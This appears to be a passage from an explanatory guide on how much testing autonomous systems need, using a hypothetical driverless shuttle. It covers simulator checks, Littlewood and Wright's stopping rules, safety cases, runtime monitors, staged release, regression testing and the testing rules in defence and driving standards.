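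If the more accurate tests confirm the results of the less accurate ones, the testers add more components or a wider range of conditions and start again. If the results conflict, the less accurate tests usually rely on a faulty model or assumption, which the testers should find and fix before rerunning the batch.

This could shorten the shuttle's review queue. If one simulator error caused 4,000 of the 10,094 flags, the team could suspend the tests that trigger that error until someone fixed the simulator.

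According to the guidebook, a test adds little evidence when people already know that the system will fail or easily succeed. That makes sense when the aim is to find faults, but easy conditions matter for estimating a failure rate because most of the service takes place in them. In the earlier rain example, a fifth of the shuttle's failures happened outside heavy rain.

Dropping a condition as too easy is riskier when success there is only predicted. The accurate tests can expose a faulty model only in conditions where the team runs them, so if the model wrongly predicts success and the team drops the condition, nothing later in the cycle will correct the mistake. A team relying on the model-car simulator described earlier would have dropped the bend as too easy, because the simulator showed none of the modular software's failures there.

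A simulator can match reality well overall and still fail to predict results within some conditions. In one of Badithela and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm had to pick up objects from four positions, one harder than the rest. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.59 across all four positions, but about −0.05 across the three easier ones. The simulated scores distinguished the hard position from the others but did not predict which trials would go wrong in the easier positions, which are the conditions a team would be most tempted to drop.

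The shuttle team can guard against simulator errors by running live tests on a random sample of the conditions it would otherwise skip. Suppose it has 1,000 conditions and 100 live tests, and the simulator predicts easy success in 900 of the conditions. The team could spend 80 tests on the 100 doubtful conditions and 20 on a random selection from the 900. If 20% of the predicted successes were actually failures, as in Sorokin and colleagues' reruns of the pedestrian scenario, the 20 tests would almost certainly find at least one. If 5% were failures, the chance would be about 65%, and if 1% were, it would be 18%. These chances would be lower if the shuttle failed only some of the time in those conditions.

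Predictions that a system will handle a condition easily also go out of date. A camera update could make the shuttle worse in light rain, a condition the team stopped testing months ago because the old version handled it well. The team should record which software and simulator versions it relied on when it dropped each condition, and retest a sample of the dropped conditions when either changes.

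## When is there enough evidence to stop testing?

Testing can end because the money runs out or because the results meet a criterion. Suppose the shuttle team needs 30,000 approaches without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, but can pay for only 12,000. If none of those fails, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one in 4,000. The team can report that limit, ask for more money or propose a more restricted service, but it has not met its target.

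The team also has to choose its stopping criterion before it sees the results. If it checks the figures every evening and stops the first time they look good, it is more likely to pass a bad system. It should also decide in advance what to do if the system fails partway through the test.

### A longer test after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied when to stop testing in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, following discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor must shut down. If assessors start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, they need 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that the software meets this requirement.

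If the software fails during the test, a regulator will want the fault removed. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Software that still failed once in 1,000 demands after each repair would have a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so it would eventually pass if tested enough times.

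Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand since testing began. After r failures in N demands, the assessors' belief about the failure rate p is proportional to

pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ.

The test ends when 99% of this distribution lies below 0.001. That takes 4,602 demands in total with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two.

Suppose the software fails on the 1,000th demand. After the repair, it must complete another 6,635 − 1,000 = 5,635 demands without a failure, which is more than the original test required. If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it has faced 3,500 in total and needs another 8,402 − 3,500 = 4,902 failure-free demands.

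This failure-rate rule can still make the next test easier. If the software fails on the very last demand of the first test, it needs only 2,033 more. Littlewood and Wright also object that 99% confidence in a limit leaves out how bad the software might be in the remaining 1% of cases. They prefer a prediction rule, which sets the chance that the next n₀ demands will all succeed. After r failures in N demands, that chance is approximately

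(N/(N + n₀))ʳ⁺¹.

Requiring a 99% chance of 46 successes in a row also takes 4,602 demands without a failure at the start. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 9,229 demands.

| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Further clean demands, failure-rate rule | Further clean demands, prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 | 7,196 |
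| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the prediction rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the one before. The rule also makes bad software less likely to pass on a second attempt. If repairs left the software's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 demands, its chance of passing within two tests would be about 2% if it repeated the same test, 1.6% under the failure-rate rule and just over 1% under the prediction rule.

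Testers sometimes group similar demands, such as all those involving a broken pipe. They must then run all 4,602 demands in the set even after a failure, because the failed demand might not have come first in a random order. One failure in the set would require 2,033 more demands under the failure-rate rule.

Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright defend it because faults differ widely in how often they cause failures, and the one just removed may have rarely caused any. The assumption is too optimistic if the repair introduces a worse fault, a problem they acknowledge but leave unsolved.

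### How companies decide

Few driving companies can reduce the decision to stop testing to one such rule. For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries, for 45 to 75 minutes each. The researchers coded the transcripts without a prepared list of categories, then merged the codes into themes.

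The interviewees combined several criteria: written requirements, coverage, collision and success rates, certification tests, and comparisons with human drivers. Two relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Two others said that time and resources also affected how much they tested. Some companies looked for a point at which the system kept behaving as expected as mileage grew, but one interviewee stressed how hard it was to know how much road data that required.

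None described an established way to tell when scenario coverage or realism was good enough. They had ways to add scenarios, such as collecting road data and generating new combinations, but a growing collection doesn't show how much is still missing.

Nine interviews can't establish that no company has such a method. The researchers already knew seven of the participants or had contacts with them through earlier industry work, and they relied on what participants told them instead of inspecting the companies' tests. Still, the interviewees came from car makers and technology companies in Europe and Asia, and five had at least seven years' experience in the field.

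One interviewee also described critical failures that testers could not reproduce under the same conditions. Such failures make any stopping rule harder to apply, because the team can't easily confirm that it has removed the fault.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

Since tests cannot cover every situation, IDA, the institute for which Sparrow and colleagues wrote, argues that developers need another way to provide assurance. They can use a safety case, which combines tests with other evidence. Developers start with a broad claim, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route", and divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence.

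Take the claim that the shuttle will stop before it reaches a pedestrian it has detected. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration, it needs to detect the person at a distance of at least

vt + v²/(2a).

A vehicle travelling at 20 km/h needs 7.9 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. Engineers might prove mathematically that the braking software always brakes in time if these assumptions hold. The proof would cover every permitted speed, including those between 17 and 18 km/h that a grid of tests can miss.

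The proof doesn't show that its assumptions are true. Track tests have to establish the deceleration, including on wet leaves, where a value of 1.5 m/s² would increase the stopping distance to 13.1 metres. Measurements on the real control computer support the assumed reaction time, and simulated and live tests support the assumption that the camera software detects people far enough away. The team also analyses hazards to find cases outside the proof, such as someone stepping out from behind a van 3 metres ahead. It might then limit the shuttle to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, so that it can stop within 2.7 metres.

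Records from service then show whether the assumptions still hold. If the brakes wear faster than expected, the team has to revise the case even if no one has been hurt.

Doubts about individual claims add up. If assessors are 98% confident in each of the three assumptions, their combined doubt could be as much as 6%, not counting any doubt about whether the proof matches the software on the vehicle. A long case with many weak claims can therefore be less convincing than a short one. Some interviewees told Song and colleagues that learned systems are harder to justify in this way, and one said the top-level question of what is "safe enough" remains difficult even with a well-structured case.

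### Restricting the service or adding a monitor

A team that can't support a claim can change the claim or the system. In the earlier invented example, heavy rain fell during 2% of approaches. The shuttle failed in one of every 250 approaches in heavy rain, compared with one in 49,000 in other weather. If its makers exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, the failure rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 49,000.

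In return, they have to show that the shuttle stays out of heavy rain. The shuttle or its operator must recognise the rain in time, and the shuttle must reach a safe place if a storm starts during a trip. If a rain sensor missed one heavy shower in ten, the shuttle would make some approaches in heavy rain, and its overall failure rate would be about one in 35,000, assuming the missed showers are no more dangerous than the others. By the 3/n rule, detecting 30 separate showers without a miss would support a miss rate below 10%, which is far less work than a long driving trial in heavy rain.

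A runtime monitor is a separate device or program that checks the operating system's behavior against set limits and intervenes when the system crosses one. For example, a laser sensor could apply the shuttle's brakes whenever an object came within its stopping distance. If the main software failed once in 10,000 approaches and the monitor prevented 99% of those failures, the shuttle would fail once in a million approaches.

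The team would need evidence for several new claims:

- The monitor detects the danger early enough to act.
- Its emergency stops don't injure passengers or cause collisions from behind.
- It seldom stops the shuttle without a reason.
- It works in the conditions that make the main software fail.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of the main software's failures, testers would need to see it catch about 300 failures without missing any. In ordinary service, that many failures would take about three million approaches. Testers can instead cause failures deliberately, for example by making the camera software ignore a pedestrian dummy, but these may be easier to catch than real ones. If a fifth of real failures happened in spray that also blinded the laser, the monitor could catch at most 80% of real failures, and the combined failure rate would be at least one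 in 50,000 approaches.

### What official rules demand

All six rules and standards in the table leave the developer or tester to justify the amount of testing, rather than setting one number of tests or one coverage target for every system.

| Document and version | What it demands | Who assesses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Manual 5000.101, December 2024 | Criteria for adequate testing, and reasons for conclusions about the full range of operating conditions | Military test organisations, with oversight of selected programmes by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
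| US Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Testing that gives "sufficient confidence", with no figure attached | Test officials, then senior officials for weapons that need their approval |
| ISO 34502, 2022 | A systematic method for deriving and evaluating driving scenarios | The developer, or an outside reviewer if a customer or regulator wants one |
| ISO 21448, 2022 | Acceptance criteria and validation targets that the developer sets and justifies | The developer, with the same possibility of outside review |
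| UL 4600, third edition, 2023 | A safety case that justifies the evidence, including the testing | The developer and an independent assessor |
| United Nations driving rules, adopted June 2026 | A safety case, safety management, tests and monitoring in service | An approval authority or its technical service, in countries that approve vehicle types |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives two examples of how testers might define adequacy. They can measure how much the test data differ from the training data, or check whether the test data contain the same combinations of conditions as the real environment. Testers must also withhold an independent set of test data from the developers so that nobody can tune the system to it. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because test procedures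 for them are not yet mature.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing in proportion to the possible consequences of using force against an unintended target. Tests must include enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles, are exempt from senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for others in cases of urgent military need.

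According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so a newer version may have replaced the January 2023 text. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft law would make the existing review a legal requirement and specify criteria for testing. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate text.

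The civilian standards cover different problems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to detect someone in low sun. ISO 34502 applies to motorways and similar limited-access roads, so the shuttle's makers could borrow its method but could not take their pedestrian-crossing tests directly from it. UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly.

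A fixed number would be easier to check, but the same number could be far too low for one system and wasteful for another. Developers could also tune their software to a fixed list of scenarios. Without a fixed number, assessors have to use more judgment, and two of them may accept different evidence. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees described a compromise in which predefined certification scenarios set a minimum and human driving sets a higher standard.

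### Releasing the system in stages

Even a good safety case depends on assumptions about the road that operators can fully check only in real service. In a staged release, the operator starts with a few vehicles in easy conditions and expands only if the results meet a criterion set in advance. One company in the interview study used staged releases with a mileage target for each phase.

Suppose everyone missed a fault that makes the shuttle fail once in 500 approaches. If the operator began with 100 shuttles each making 200 approaches a day, it could expect 40 failures on the first day. With one shuttle, it could expect the first failure after two or three days, and a safety driver on board might prevent it from hurting anyone.

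Littlewood and Wright's prediction rule can help set the size of each stage. For a 95% chance that the next stage contains no failures, it can be about one nineteenth as long as the failure-free record so far. After 19,000 failure-free approaches with a safety driver, or about three months of service by one shuttle, the operator could allow 1,000 approaches without a safety driver. Any approach on which the driver had to prevent a failure would count as a failure. Expansion would be slow, since the record would take about 14 stages to double, but the rule doesn't account for other evidence in the safety case.

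The main objection to staged release is that it makes the public part of the test. Passengers can choose to board, but pedestrians have not agreed to take part and may gain nothing from the service. A sign on the shuttle doesn't solve this, because people who live on the route can't easily avoid the shuttle.

Supporters can reply that private testing never removes all uncertainty, so the first day of service always carries some risk to the public. New human drivers impose a similar risk. Delay can also lead to more deaths if the system is safer than the drivers it would replace, and Waymo's injury record suggests this is possible. But nobody has such a record for a new system before its release, so its developers can't justify the trial by assuming the system is safer.

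A stronger reply is that the operator can limit the risk to the public. It can finish the tests that a simulator or track allows, make the safety case before the first trip, publish incidents, and give an independent body the power to stop the service. The objection then has much less force than against a company that used the street to find faults it could have found on a track. It still has some force because the people at risk haven't chosen to take that risk, which is a reason for a public authority to make the decision instead of the company.

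### What to repeat after a software change

Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. For ordinary code, engineers can trace which other parts depend on the changed code and focus their tests on those. They can't do this reliably for a retrained neural network, because training on pictures of umbrellas may also change how it responds to prams.

| Change to the shuttle (illustrative) | Tests to repeat |
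|---|---|
| Text on the passenger display | The display and a short general check, once engineers have shown that it cannot affect the driving software |
| Rule for when to brake | Every kind of encounter that involves braking, including the effect on passengers and on traffic behind |
| Retrained camera network | Detection in all listed conditions, including those the old version handled easily, and then whole-vehicle tests |
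| New brakes or tyres | Stopping distances on each road surface, and any proof that relies on them |
| New version of the monitor | Deliberately caused failures and needless stops |
| New route | Conditions that are new or more common there |

After any change to the driving software, the team should replay its recorded failures, including those from much older versions. A replay can show that a known failure has returned, but the team also needs new tests to look for failures the change may have introduced. If engineers use the same tests after every update, they may gradually fit the software to them, which is one reason to withhold some test data from the engineers and add to it over time.

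Some tests have to take place on the vehicle itself. One interviewee told Song and colleagues that a network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer. A team that tests only the original network has not tested the version that drives the shuttle.

The Department of Defense directive links the amount of retesting to how much the system's behaviour has changed. Testers check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states, which are conditions the system itself can be in. Each new or revised state may need its own tests. If the change affects how the system moves between states, testers may have to retest the whole system. For example, a shuttle that could only drive or stop might gain a mode in which it creeps forward to see past a van. Its testers would have to examine the creeping itself, when the shuttle starts to creep,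 and whether it stops when a child appears.

A weapon must also go through the senior review again if its algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to take it outside its earlier approval. The surroundings can change without any new software, so the military has to monitor weapons in service for changes that call for more testing. Under the Department of Defense manual, test organisations must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. The shuttle's operator would need to test these fallbacks before relying on them, because an old version may not work with a new camera or map.
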